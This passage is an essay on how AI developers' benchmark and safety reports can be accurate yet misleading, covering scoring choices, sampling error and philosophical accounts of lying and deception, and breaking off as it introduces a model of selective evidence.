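# Accurate but misleading: how AI developers report capability and safety results

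## What capability and safety reports contain and how their numbers are made

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers of large AI models publish test results when they release a new model. Some results concern capability, such as the share of programming tasks the model completes. Others concern safety, such as how often the model oversteps its instructions or whether it would help somebody make a weapon. The developer runs many of these tests itself, decides which results to publish and writes the accompanying text. A report is accurate but misleading when its numbers are true but its readers still come to believe something false.

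Invented results seem to be rare. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Lawrence Chan judged that specific claims about benchmark scores are nearly always correct, while headline claims often mislead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The score depends on both the model and a series of decisions about the test that most readers never hear about.

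### The documents and their readers

The first document most people see is the announcement, a web page written to sell the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model came out in September 2026, opens by calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" ("aligned" means, roughly, that the model does what people intend). Sections on computer use, coding, science and cybersecurity follow, with praise from customers in between. The comparison table further down has forty rows of benchmark results and six columns of models, two of them OpenAI's, with seventeen footnotes underneath.

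The system card is a separate, more technical document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, on the company's internal use of the model, on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, on the model's ability to speed up AI research, and on safeguards. Anthropic's cards mix safety findings with ordinary capability scores. Both companies revise their cards after publication and log the changes.

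Buyers use the numbers in these reports to choose a model. Journalists repeat them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* listed benchmark scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 alongside those of its rivals, in the month when Anthropic expected to list its shares. Investors are also part of the audience, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* linked the claims for GPT-6 Astra to OpenAI's own planned listing. Officials read the numbers too. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warned that questionable readings of benchmark results already shape decisions on regulation and funding. Researchers are the readers most likely to check the footnotes.

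### One score, from benchmark to headline

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, promising "a new standard for professional work" in its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one of the announced results, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) also described, the model scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step assignments. Its estimated cost per task was about 5% of Fable's. This score is a useful example because several of the decisions behind it are public.

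The developer first chooses from dozens of benchmarks, and the reader does not see the ones it tried and left out. Chan noted that OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had recently used for Claude 3, and he wondered whether the new model did worse on the other four. A developer can write its own tests too. Eight rows in the GPT-6 Astra table are labeled "internal", and outsiders generally cannot rerun those tests. The developer also chooses how to describe each benchmark. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a report may describe a benchmark by its hardest tasks when the model solved the easier ones.

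Reports also state the model version, but one name can cover several systems. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone. In an earlier generation, requests that triggered Fable's safety filter went to an older model instead. R&D World (2026) traced the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the older, weaker model.

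The same mechanism affects the Agents' Last Exam result. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but IBTimes UK noted that Fable 5.2's covered 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model. If Fable scored 60% on the 113, its score on all 122 would have been about 63% with full marks on the other nine and about 56% with none, so Astra's lead could have been anything from 2.5 to 10 points. On that assumption Astra stays ahead, but the size of its lead is much less certain than a figure with a decimal place suggests.

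A test also needs software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, that supplies prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying. Small changes to its settings can change a score a lot. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on recent security flaws in the Chrome browser, and its table lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's figure an artifact of a 300-turn limit that paying customers would not face, and adds that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. With that figure, Astra's score is a little over three times Sol's, rather than the seven times a reader would take from the table alone.

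Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. The simplest measure is the single-attempt score (pass@1), the share of tasks a model solves when it answers once. An any-of-k score (pass@k) counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a majority-vote score (cons@k), the model answers many times and only its most common answer counts. A stricter measure counts a task as solved only if every attempt succeeds. OpenAI used this measure for GPT-6.2 Astra on a test of spreadsheet analysis, where the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

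These measures can give very different scores for the same model, all of them accurate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving any given task on each try, and the tries are independent. Its single-attempt score is about 60%. Its any-of-four score is about 97%, because it fails all four tries only 2.6% of the time. With five tries, it scores about 68% if at least three answers must be correct (a majority vote) and about 8% if all five must be.

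Models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so their attempts are not independent. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported both single-attempt and any-of-four scores. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol's attempts had been independent, with the same 55.9% chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four. Readers therefore can't calculate one kind of score from the other, and they learn very little from comparing one model's any-of-four score with another's single-attempt score.

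Most current models also have settings for how long they work on an answer. The computing used while answering is called test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computing used in training. For Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting, which is below its maximum, and compared it with Fable at Fable's maximum. This choice, if anything, puts Astra at a disadvantage on score. But it probably makes the "5% of the cost" figure more favorable to Astra, because a model's top setting is usually its most expensive and only Fable was run at its top setting.

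More computing does not always improve a score. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally attributed Fable's best result on the Vending-Bench benchmark to "max effort", but Anthropic corrected this to "high effort". When a developer tries every setting and reports the best score, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra ("Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort"), a customer who picks one setting may not get the reported results.

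The next step is marking the answers. The 5.5-point lead is on a partial-credit measure, which rewards unfinished work. Suppose one model completes 90% of every assignment, while another completes half the assignments perfectly and makes no progress on the rest. Partial credit gives them 90% and 50%. If only finished assignments count, they get 0% and 50%, so the second model leads. The marker is often itself an AI model. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists an "Equality Checker LLM", a language model that checks answers. For a medical benchmark in the GPT-6 Astra table, OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to mark both its own models and Anthropic's. This followed the benchmark's intended procedure, and nothing in the numbers shows that GPT-5.4 favoured OpenAI's models, but few readers of the table would guess that an OpenAI model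 did the marking.

The analysis after marking matters just as much in safety tests, where a low score is usually good news. OpenAI studied whether GPT-4 helped students and experts with five stages of making a biological weapon. Chan reports that students with GPT-4 did better on three stages and experts on all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate hypotheses, applied a statistical correction that made the threshold for significance five times as strict, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages are parts of one task, that OpenAI should have added their scores together, and that the total shows a significant effect. The correction is standard for unrelated tests, but Chan disputes that these tests were unrelated, and a reader who saw only OpenAI's conclusion would not know about the disagreement.

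Developers also choose which rival models to compare their own with. In 2024, Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4, using figures OpenAI had published in March 2023. By then OpenAI was offering GPT-4 Turbo, and Chan found that Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. He did not think the comparison unreasonable, and from his own use he thought Opus was slightly better. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o compared scores obtained under different conditions. OpenAI let GPT-4o reason step by step on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and compared its 88.7% with the scores of rivals that had answered directly. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

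Reports can also omit rivals' scores. Thirteen of the forty rows for GPT-6 Astra give no score for any other company's model. OpenAI explains three of these gaps by saying that the two Claude Fable models refuse most of the questions. It also writes that Astra "causes fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier models tested". The table supports this for three Claude models but has no score for Google's Gemini, and the claim remains true because it covers only the models tested. When a report does include a rival's score, it may differ from the one the rival published. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, but two months later Hindustan Times listed the same model at 68.1% on that benchmark in its coverage of Fable 5.2.

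A bar chart can make a small gap between scores look large. If the scores were 64.5% and 59%, the bars would be nearly equal in height on an axis starting at zero, but the first would be more than twice as tall as the second on an axis starting at 55%.

The last step is the headline. IBTimes UK wrote in its headline that OpenAI claimed its model "Beats Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the Cost". The headline omits the benchmark, the partial credit, the unequal settings and the nine missing tasks, though the article includes them. Developers simplify their results in the same way. OpenAI's announcement calls GPT-6 Astra the world's most intelligent model, but its table shows Astra scoring 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over many tests, behind three Claude models, the best of which scores 65.7. OpenAI also calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date,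 though a Claude model is narrowly ahead in three of the table's six coding rows. OpenAI deserves some credit for printing those rows, but they don't help a reader who sees only the first sentence.

### Sampling error

Even with every decision held fixed, a score depends partly on luck, because the tasks are a sample of those someone might have set. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 61% to 79%. Halving the interval requires four times as many tasks.

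For a score near 60% on 122 tasks, the margin of error is up to about 9 points either way, which is wider than Astra's 5.5-point lead. The lead may still be real, because when two models face the same tasks, many of those tasks are hard for both or easy for both, and the difference between their scores is often steadier than either score. Checking whether it is would require the results for each task. The Chrome test has only 20 flaws, so the interval around Astra's 39% runs from about 18% to 60%.

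Reporting the best of several runs also tends to inflate a score. If five settings of a model each had a true success rate of 70% and were tested on 100 tasks, the highest of the five scores would overstate that rate by up to about 5 points on average. Averaging the scores avoids this. Anthropic averaged its main results for Claude Mythos Preview over five trials at one setting, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of that model's system card.

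Some publishers print a margin of error with each score, including Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In late November 2026, its web development ranking had Claude Fable 5.2 at 1822 ± 15 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1820 ± 11. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings from the Chinese news site IT之家, told readers to treat the two as tied. By contrast, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described a lead of 59 to 58 on the Artificial Analysis index as "narrowly beating Claude Opus 5.5", with no margin of error beside it.

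### False, flawed, leaked or misleading

People who complain about a benchmark score may have any of four different faults in mind, and each calls for a different remedy.

A reported number may simply be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first gave 70.7% for a result that was 70.6%, and OpenAI revised several medical scores in the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September 2026. Errors like these are mostly small, and a correction fixes them.

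A benchmark's answer key may contain mistakes, or its marking rules may reject good solutions. A developer can then report the score faithfully, but the score will still be a poor measure of what the benchmark is meant to test. Fixing these flaws is up to whoever maintains the benchmark.

A high score may reflect memory if the model saw the questions during training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that memory had contributed to that score, so it built the newer test on which Astra scored 39.0%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI warns that some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Training on public questions does not compromise a score that comes from other questions. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly stated that the company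 had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, when the model had also trained on public test puzzles. Anthropic corrected the statement and replaced a chart of public-test scores with results from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on.

Readers may also draw a false conclusion from a correct score on a sound benchmark with fresh questions. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPQA, a respected set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, but companies have used it as evidence of "reasoning" in general. The test can be valid for the narrow claim without being valid for the broad one. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. GPT-4o's 88.7% was misleading because it was compared with a score obtained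 under different conditions, though both scores were correct. Such statements can be deceptive without any intent to deceive, if a reader could reasonably draw the false conclusion from them. Chan accepts that many exaggerated claims are honest, because even specialists find it hard to know how well a model performs. A changelog can't correct these misleading statements, since they contain no wrong figure to replace.

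## Lying, misleading and deceptiveness: the philosophical tests

A true statement can leave its audience with the same false belief as a lie. Philosophers often illustrate this with a dying woman who asks her doctor for news of her son. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows he has since died. "He's fine" would be a lie. "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" is true, but the woman would probably draw the same conclusion from it. Most misleading claims about AI models are like the second answer. Philosophers disagree about what separates misleading from lying, whether it is morally any better, and whether a speaker can mislead without being at fault.

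### Lying and misleading

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (James Mahon, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying. A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Honest mistakes, such as a misprinted score, are therefore not lies.

The doctor's second answer relies on what the philosopher Paul Grice called implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. Suppose a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is open, or at least may be, though the passer-by didn't say so. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy student and praises only his English and his attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good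 at philosophy.

Such conclusions depend on the expectation that speakers follow a norm of quantity, which Stephen John (2018) borrows from Grice in *Scientific deceit*. Under this norm, speakers should give as much relevant information as they can, so a teacher with something good to say about the student's philosophy would have said it. Lawrence Chan read OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o the way people read Grice's letter when he wondered about the benchmarks missing from it. Most readers can't do that, because they don't know which tests are missing. They are more likely to take the published scores as a fair summary of what the company knows. If the company engages in selective reporting, choosing which of its true results to publish by how they look, these readers are misled because they expect it to follow the norm.

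Because people convey so much without saying it, a definition of lying has to settle what counts as saying something. Jennifer Saul addresses this question in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of her examples is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky that "there is no improper relationship." The statement was true if the relationship was over when he spoke, but it still suggested that there had never been one.

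Setting aside metaphor, irony and slips of the tongue, Saul holds that people lie when they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they vouch for its truth. She also defines "what is said" narrowly, so context can add to it only when the sentence could not be true or false without the addition. "Charla's had enough" needs an addition because nobody can tell whether it is true without knowing what Charla has had enough of. Clinton's sentence is complete without "and there never was", so those words are not part of what he said. On a much looser view, what is said is whatever a reasonable person would report the sentence as saying, and most misleading statements would be lies.

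OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra "causes fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier models tested" has the same structure as Clinton's. The word "tested" limits the claim to a group of models that excludes Google's Gemini, but a reader may well conclude that Astra causes fewer misaligned outcomes than Gemini too.

Viebahn (2021) argues in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction* that definitions of lying based on a narrow notion of saying miss some lies. A gardener with a dreadful crop who tells a friend "I've got tomatoes coming out of my ears" seems to be lying, though she doesn't mean it literally. A man who asks "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" when he knows that John has no car also seems to be lying, though he has only asked a question. On Viebahn's account, liars commit themselves to something they believe to be false, while misleaders avoid that commitment.

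His test for commitment is whether the speaker could consistently dismiss a listener's challenge to show that she knows the thing in question. A doctor who said "He's fine" couldn't, but a doctor who said that she saw the son yesterday could reply that she never claimed he was fine today. The reply sounds pedantic but doesn't contradict anything she said. She would have more trouble with a milder question, such as what makes her think he is still fine, because she did suggest that he was. OpenAI is in a similar position over Gemini, since it could consistently say that it made no claim about models it hadn't tested.

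In *Saying, commitment, and the lying–misleading distinction*, Marsili and Löhr argue that this test is circular. To know whether the doctor's dismissal is consistent, we must already know whether she took on the commitment, which is what the test was meant to establish. They also think the test wrongly counts some people as lying. Someone who asserts P, and later asserts that P implies Q, is committed to Q, and on Viebahn's account could count as lying about Q without ever asserting it. Finally, they doubt that ordinary speakers commit themselves to showing that they know what they assert. If a listener already agrees that snakes are ovoviviparous, it would be odd for her to keep demanding proof that the speaker knows it.

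Marsili and Löhr return to defining lying by what is said, but slightly broaden what counts as said. When a speaker can't have meant the literal words, the meaning that replaces them counts as said, so the gardener lies. The doctor's second answer still doesn't count as a lie, because she means her literal words and only suggests something further. All these accounts agree about the doctor, so the choice between them rarely matters for a benchmark table. However, Marsili and Löhr note that when researchers ask people whether statements like the doctor's are lies, the average ratings are often near the midpoint of the scale.

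### Whether misleading is better than lying

Many people feel that the doctor does better to mislead than to lie. Jonathan Adler defended this view with an argument drawn from Kant, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He argued that a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, while a misleader is only partly responsible because the listener, a rational adult, made the inference herself. On this argument, the speaker's duty covers only what he says, not what the listener infers from it.

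Saul replies by comparing two mugging victims. One keeps to safe streets, and the other walks through a dangerous area with a full wallet on show. The reckless victim did more to bring the mugging about, but the mugger is no less to blame. In the same way, a listener's part in forming a false belief doesn't reduce the speaker's guilt. The reviewer finds the comparison unsettling. A misled listener has to form the belief, whereas a mugging requires nothing from its victim, and this difference may be enough to defend Adler's argument.

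John argues that even if listeners sometimes share responsibility for being misled, they do so only when they are about as well placed as the speaker to notice that a statement is misleading. Members of the public are usually less well placed than the scientists they listen to. They may lack the training to question a claim, and those who have the training may lack the money or institutional standing to do so.

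John's point seems the strongest of these when applied to AI developers, but how it applies depends on the reader. A researcher who can rerun a public benchmark, and who knows that conditions vary, bears some responsibility for a hasty conclusion. A buyer cannot check a row that OpenAI labels "internal", so it is a weak defence to tell her that she drew the inference herself.

### Intent, and documents with many authors

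Most philosophers also require intent for deception. Mahon gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. He explains that without intent, the definition would be far too broad. It would count a white object that looks red under a red lamp as deceiving people. It would also count Steffi, who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, when her friend Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers, including Adler, accept that people can deceive inadvertently. Those who disagree usually use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Deceiving doesn't require a falsehood, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Clinton's sentence as a "palter", a truthful statement made with the intent to mislead.

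The traditional definition of deception requires intent, which makes sense when one person is talking to another but is much harder to apply to a document that many people wrote. Suppose one team at a company runs the tests, another picks the rows for a table, an editor cuts a caveat to save space, and someone else writes the headline. Each believes their part is accurate, and none wants readers to believe anything false. Readers end up with the same false belief they would have had if one person had planned it, but under the traditional definition no deception has taken place.

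John describes the same difficulty in medicine. Teams in several countries run a trial, other people pool and analyse the results, and a professional writer tidies up the paper. Possibly no contributor believes every claim in it, and the group is usually too loose to have beliefs or intentions of its own. John treats whichever person or group plays the role of producing the claim as the speaker, and accepts that this speaker may be "mindless". But a mindless speaker can't intend anything, so anyone applying a definition of deception that requires intent has to look for that intent in particular people, and outsiders rarely have the documents to find it.

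### De Winter and Kosolosky's definition

De Winter and Kosolosky, in *The epistemic integrity of scientific research* (2013), define deceptiveness as a property of statements and leave intent out altogether. Suppose that a person P1 makes a statement s to a person P2. The statement is deceptive to P2 if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

- (i) P1 presents s to P2 as true.
- (ii) Either (a) s is false, or (b) P2 infers some false statement s′ from s, and it is legitimate for P2 to do so.

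The factors that bear on whether an inference is legitimate include what is usually the case when statements like s are true, what people like P1 usually mean by them, and anything P1 says about how to interpret s.

De Winter and Kosolosky defend each part by showing what would go wrong without it. Without condition (i), a scientist who describes a false hypothesis in order to reject it would count as deceptive. Condition (ii)(a) is needed to count a scientist as deceptive when he falsely says that smoking doesn't increase the risk of lung cancer to an audience that distrusts him and infers nothing. Condition (ii)(b) is needed to count true statements that mislead. Without the word "legitimate", an audience could make a statement deceptive by drawing an absurd conclusion from it, such as hearing that smoking increases the risk of cancer and inferring that the earth is flat.

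Their main example is a clinical trial in which some patients get the best dose of a new drug and the others get too little of a competing one. More patients recover on the new drug, and the study leader reports this without mentioning the doses. The report is true, so condition (ii)(a) does not apply. But readers infer that the new drug did better than an adequate dose of its competitor, which is false because nobody in the trial received one. The inference is legitimate, because people generally assume that such trials use adequate doses and the study leader said nothing to the contrary. The report is therefore deceptive under (ii)(b), even if the study leader meant no harm. It isn't deceptive to a reader who already assumes that the competing dose was too small, because that reader doesn't draw the false conclusion.

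The account also covers companies. In 2001 the drug company Merck announced that it had "reconfirmed the favorable cardiovascular safety profile" of its painkiller Vioxx. De Winter and Kosolosky argue that readers could legitimately infer that Merck had enough evidence to accept that the drug was safe, when it did not. They contrast this with a plain falsehood. Merck scientists reported 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx in one trial, when there had been 20.

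A statement can be more or less deceptive in two ways. It is more deceptive to a particular person when that person's false inference from it is more legitimate. It is more deceptive in general when it is more deceptive to a larger percentage of the people who receive it.

The first kind of degree explains why the position of a caveat matters. De Winter and Kosolosky imagine a scientist who says that research doesn't reveal whether climate change is occurring, but means only that research can't provide complete certainty. Listeners will naturally take him to mean that the evidence is roughly balanced. If he explains himself in the next sentence, they have little excuse for continuing to think so. If he refers them to an article with the explanation in a footnote, they have a better excuse, so the footnote makes his statement less deceptive, but not by as much as an immediate explanation would.

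De Winter and Kosolosky then define the epistemic (knowledge-related) integrity of a practice, which is lower the more deceptive the statements it produces. They can therefore criticise a pattern of publication even when each publication is accurate. If researchers publish favourable findings about a drug, some of them more than once, but don't publish the unfavourable ones, readers may infer that most research favours the drug, and the publications as a whole can then be highly deceptive.

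### A true claim and a hundred readers

Suppose a developer announces, "Our model completed 80% of the tasks, and its closest rival completed 70%." Both figures are correct, but the developer stopped the rival after ten minutes on each task and gave its own model as long as it needed. Without the limit, the rival would have completed 82%. Readers may wrongly infer that the developer's model is better at these tasks.

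The announcement has a hundred readers. Sixty are members of the public who assume both models were tested under the same conditions. Thirty are software engineers who know that conditions often differ, though some won't check. Ten are specialists who read everything, including the appendix where the developer mentions the time limit.

A simple formula fits what De Winter and Kosolosky say, though they don't give one themselves. It assigns each false inference a legitimacy between 0 and 1, counts 0 for readers who don't make it, and averages over all hundred readers. With the time limit in the appendix, all sixty members of the public draw the false conclusion, with a legitimacy of, say, 0.9. Twenty of the engineers draw it too, but their inference gets 0.4 because they had reason to be careful. None of the specialists draw it. The average is (60 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4) / 100, or 0.62. The table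 shows how it might fall if the developer moved the same information closer to the claim.

| Where the time limit appears | Public (60) | Engineers (30) | Specialists (10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix | 60 misled, legitimacy 0.9 | 20 misled, legitimacy 0.4 | none misled | 0.62 |
| Footnote under the scores | 50 misled, legitimacy 0.7 | 5 misled, legitimacy 0.2 | none misled | 0.36 |
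| Same sentence as the scores | 10 misled, legitimacy 0.1 | none misled | none misled | 0.01 |

The weights are invented, but the order of the three rows doesn't depend on their exact values. As the caveat moves closer to the claim, fewer people draw the false conclusion, and those who do have less excuse. Comparing different claims is harder. A claim that misleads all hundred readers with a legitimacy of 0.4 has the same average as one that misleads fifty of them with a legitimacy of 0.8, and De Winter and Kosolosky don't say which is worse.

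An average also doesn't show which readers were misled. If the only official deciding whether to buy the model is among the sixty, it doesn't help that the ten specialists were well informed. The average doesn't depend on how wrong the readers are, either. If the rival had been capable of 99% rather than 82%, the announcement would have left readers much further from the truth, but its average in the first row would still be 0.62.

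Now suppose a newspaper reports the story under the headline "New model beats rival", and thousands more people form the false belief. De Winter and Kosolosky count only statements by people involved in the practice. If an uninvolved scientist publishes a false conclusion drawn from somebody's research, this damages the integrity of his own analysis but not that of the original research. By the same reasoning, if the developer put the time limit in the same sentence as the scores and the newspaper cut it, the newspaper is at fault.

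This limit excuses only developers whose own statements were clear. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, points out that a science journalist is usually a non-expert listener when gathering news and an expert speaker when writing it. If the journalist was one of the sixty readers who legitimately misunderstood the announcement, the developer's own statement was deceptive to her, and that counts against the developer. But the limit excuses even a developer who states the caveat clearly, knows that every headline will drop it, and publishes for the sake of the headlines.

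### Wishful speaking

That developer's case is relevant to John's account of deceit, which starts from what speakers hope to achieve. His main example is research that drug companies covertly manage. They hire firms that help choose the research questions and journals, help write the papers, and put willing academics' names on them. John cites a comparison of 96 studies of the antidepressant sertraline. All 55 studies that its manufacturer, Pfizer, funded and controlled were positive, while the other 41 were much more mixed. Most industry-sponsored papers meet the usual scientific standards, so it isn't obvious where the deceit lies.

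John begins with a simpler case, in which an epidemiologist says that a vaccine is safe because she wants parents to vaccinate their children, although she knows that the evidence doesn't yet establish its safety. John calls this wishful speaking. A speaker does it when her claim falls short of the relevant scientific standards and she makes it for the sake of the benefits that will follow if people believe it, whether or not it is true. An unsupported claim made without such a motive may be an honest error, and a well-supported claim is acceptable even if the scientist making it only wants to be famous.

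For John, whether a scientist speaks properly doesn't depend on the scientist's private beliefs. He gives the example of a creationist geologist who reports well-established findings about the distant past. The geologist speaks properly as a scientist even if he doesn't believe the findings, because scientists speak in a role and their audience relies on the standards of that role. John also argues that a scientist who implies an unsupported claim is morally no different from one who states it, since the audience usually can't tell that the claim is unsupported.

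Silence can mislead in the same way, depending on whether the audience expects the person to speak up. Most unpublished results deceive nobody, but a senior epidemiologist deceives people if she stays out of a debate about a vaccine knowing that they will take her silence to mean the vaccine is safe.

John then considers a case that combines true statements with an omission. The epidemiologist goes on the radio three mornings in a row. She reports one study that found no side effects, then a second, and then says that there is no known way the vaccine could cause them. All three statements are true, but she never mentions that animal studies did find side effects. Listeners who assume that she is telling them everything relevant will conclude that the vaccine's safety is scientifically established. John calls this extended wishful speaking. If she sends three colleagues to make the statements,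 he calls it socially extended. He thinks the sertraline pattern is probably of this kind, because each paper may be sound but somebody has arranged which papers appear.

John's argument finally returns to the laboratory, where scientific standards leave many choices open, such as which strain of rat to use. A researcher might make each of those choices to improve her chances of being able to announce that a vaccine is safe. Her claim would still meet the standards, so this isn't ordinary wishful speaking. John calls it "proleptic" (anticipatory) wishful speaking. He objects to it because she treats other people's beliefs as a means of changing their behaviour rather than as something for them to use in making their own decisions.

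John admits that this has awkward consequences. It implies that there is something wrong with choosing a test to protect patients and nothing comparably wrong with choosing one by tossing a coin, though he allows that the good of protecting patients may outweigh the wrong. By the same reasoning, a safety team that picked the harshest available test to alarm the public would be speaking wishfully, just like a marketing team that picked the easiest.

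John would agree with De Winter and Kosolosky about many examples, including the radio interviews, but he asks whether somebody has wronged an audience, which requires a motive. De Winter and Kosolosky ask how far a statement leads its audience astray, and an outsider can often answer that from the document alone.

### Objections to the definition

De Winter and Kosolosky's definition is open to the objection that "legitimate" is vague. Expectations about doses in clinical trials are settled. Expectations about AI benchmarks are less settled, and developers often compare models at different settings, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A critic could therefore call any inference legitimate, and the developer could dismiss it as careless.

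The best reply is that in most cases the definition requires only comparisons. It may be impossible to say whether an inference has a legitimacy of 0.6 or 0.7, but it is fairly clear that readers have more excuse for a mistaken inference when the caveat is in a footnote than when it is beside the number. Anyone who uses the definition can also be required to name the convention that readers relied on and show that it exists. Borderline cases will still be disputed, and much the same difficulty arises under laws on misleading advertising.

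A more troubling objection is that developers could cherry-pick their results so often that everyone comes to expect it. Readers would then stop inferring that the published scores are representative, so condition (ii)(b) would no longer apply, and the practice would seem to gain epistemic integrity because it was widely known. Philosophers of lying have a similar puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Thomas Carson's example of two hardened negotiators, each of whom knows that the other misstates his limits. Carson concludes that they aren't lying, because neither vouches for what he says.

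De Winter and Kosolosky offer part of an answer in their discussion of unpublished drug studies. They argue that readers may legitimately infer that the published findings are representative, because researchers are "supposed to" publish all their findings. On this view, an inference can be legitimate because of what people ought to do, even if they often don't do it. This is in slight tension with their definition, which mentions what is usually the case. The argument also works better for some documents than for others. Readers don't expect an advertisement to list a product's failures, but a system card is meant to report a model's tests and risks, so its readers have a stronger claim to the full results.

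This answer still doesn't cover the reader who expects the worst and infers nothing. It seems better to accept that this reader isn't deceived. But a statement that nobody believes doesn't inform anybody either, and an honest developer's results become worthless along with everyone else's. In practice, not every reader is suspicious, and those who know that developers select their results don't know how much selection there was. A careful reader might take five points off every score. If one developer has inflated its score by fifteen points and another hasn't inflated its score at all, she will be wrong about both and may well rank them in the wrong order.

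The remaining objection is that blame seems to depend on intent. Most people would judge a company that hid a bad result more harshly than one that overlooked it, even if the two published identical tables. De Winter and Kosolosky can accept this, because they measure how deceptive a statement is, and a statement can be highly deceptive without anyone intending to deceive. Their measure leaves out a distinction John draws between publication bias that arises because journals reward positive results and publication bias that arises because a company has manipulated what appears. The two may affect readers similarly, but only the manipulation is deceit.

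Some cases also fall between malice and innocence. John quotes a British government code of ethics under which scientists must not "knowingly mislead, or allow others to be misled". A developer that misleads by accident, hears about it from critics and leaves the claim up has broken the second half of that rule.

### Four questions for any claim

These arguments suggest four questions about any claim a developer makes for a model:

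1. What did the developer literally say?
2. What did readers infer from it?
3. Was the inference legitimate, given the conventions for such claims and the prominence of any disclosure?
4. How far was the inference from the truth?

The first three questions follow De Winter and Kosolosky's definition. The fourth covers the size of an error, which the definition doesn't address. Intent isn't on the list because the answers don't depend on it. It becomes relevant when somebody wants to assign blame and there is evidence of intent, such as internal messages.

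OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on flaws in the Chrome browser illustrates these questions. The company's table literally stated one score each for Astra and its predecessor, Sol. A reader would infer that Astra was about seven times as successful under comparable conditions. That inference was largely legitimate for someone who read only the table, since people usually expect scores in the same row to be comparable, but less so for anyone who also read the footnote about the limit on turns. Based on Sol's higher score in that footnote, the reader was right that Astra had improved a great deal but overestimated the improvement by a factor of about two.

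## Why selected true evidence produces false beliefs: models and experiments

OpenAI's Chrome scores could mislead because one of them depended on a limit that the table didn't mention. Readers can also reach a false conclusion from sound results if somebody else has chosen which ones they see. The American tobacco industry used this method in 1954, when its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised the research most favourable to smoking.

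### A propagandist who never lies

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a mathematical model to test whether such a strategy could work on people who reason well. The model has two options. Everybody knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is newer and succeeds slightly more often, but people know only that its success rate is either slightly higher or slightly lower than A's.

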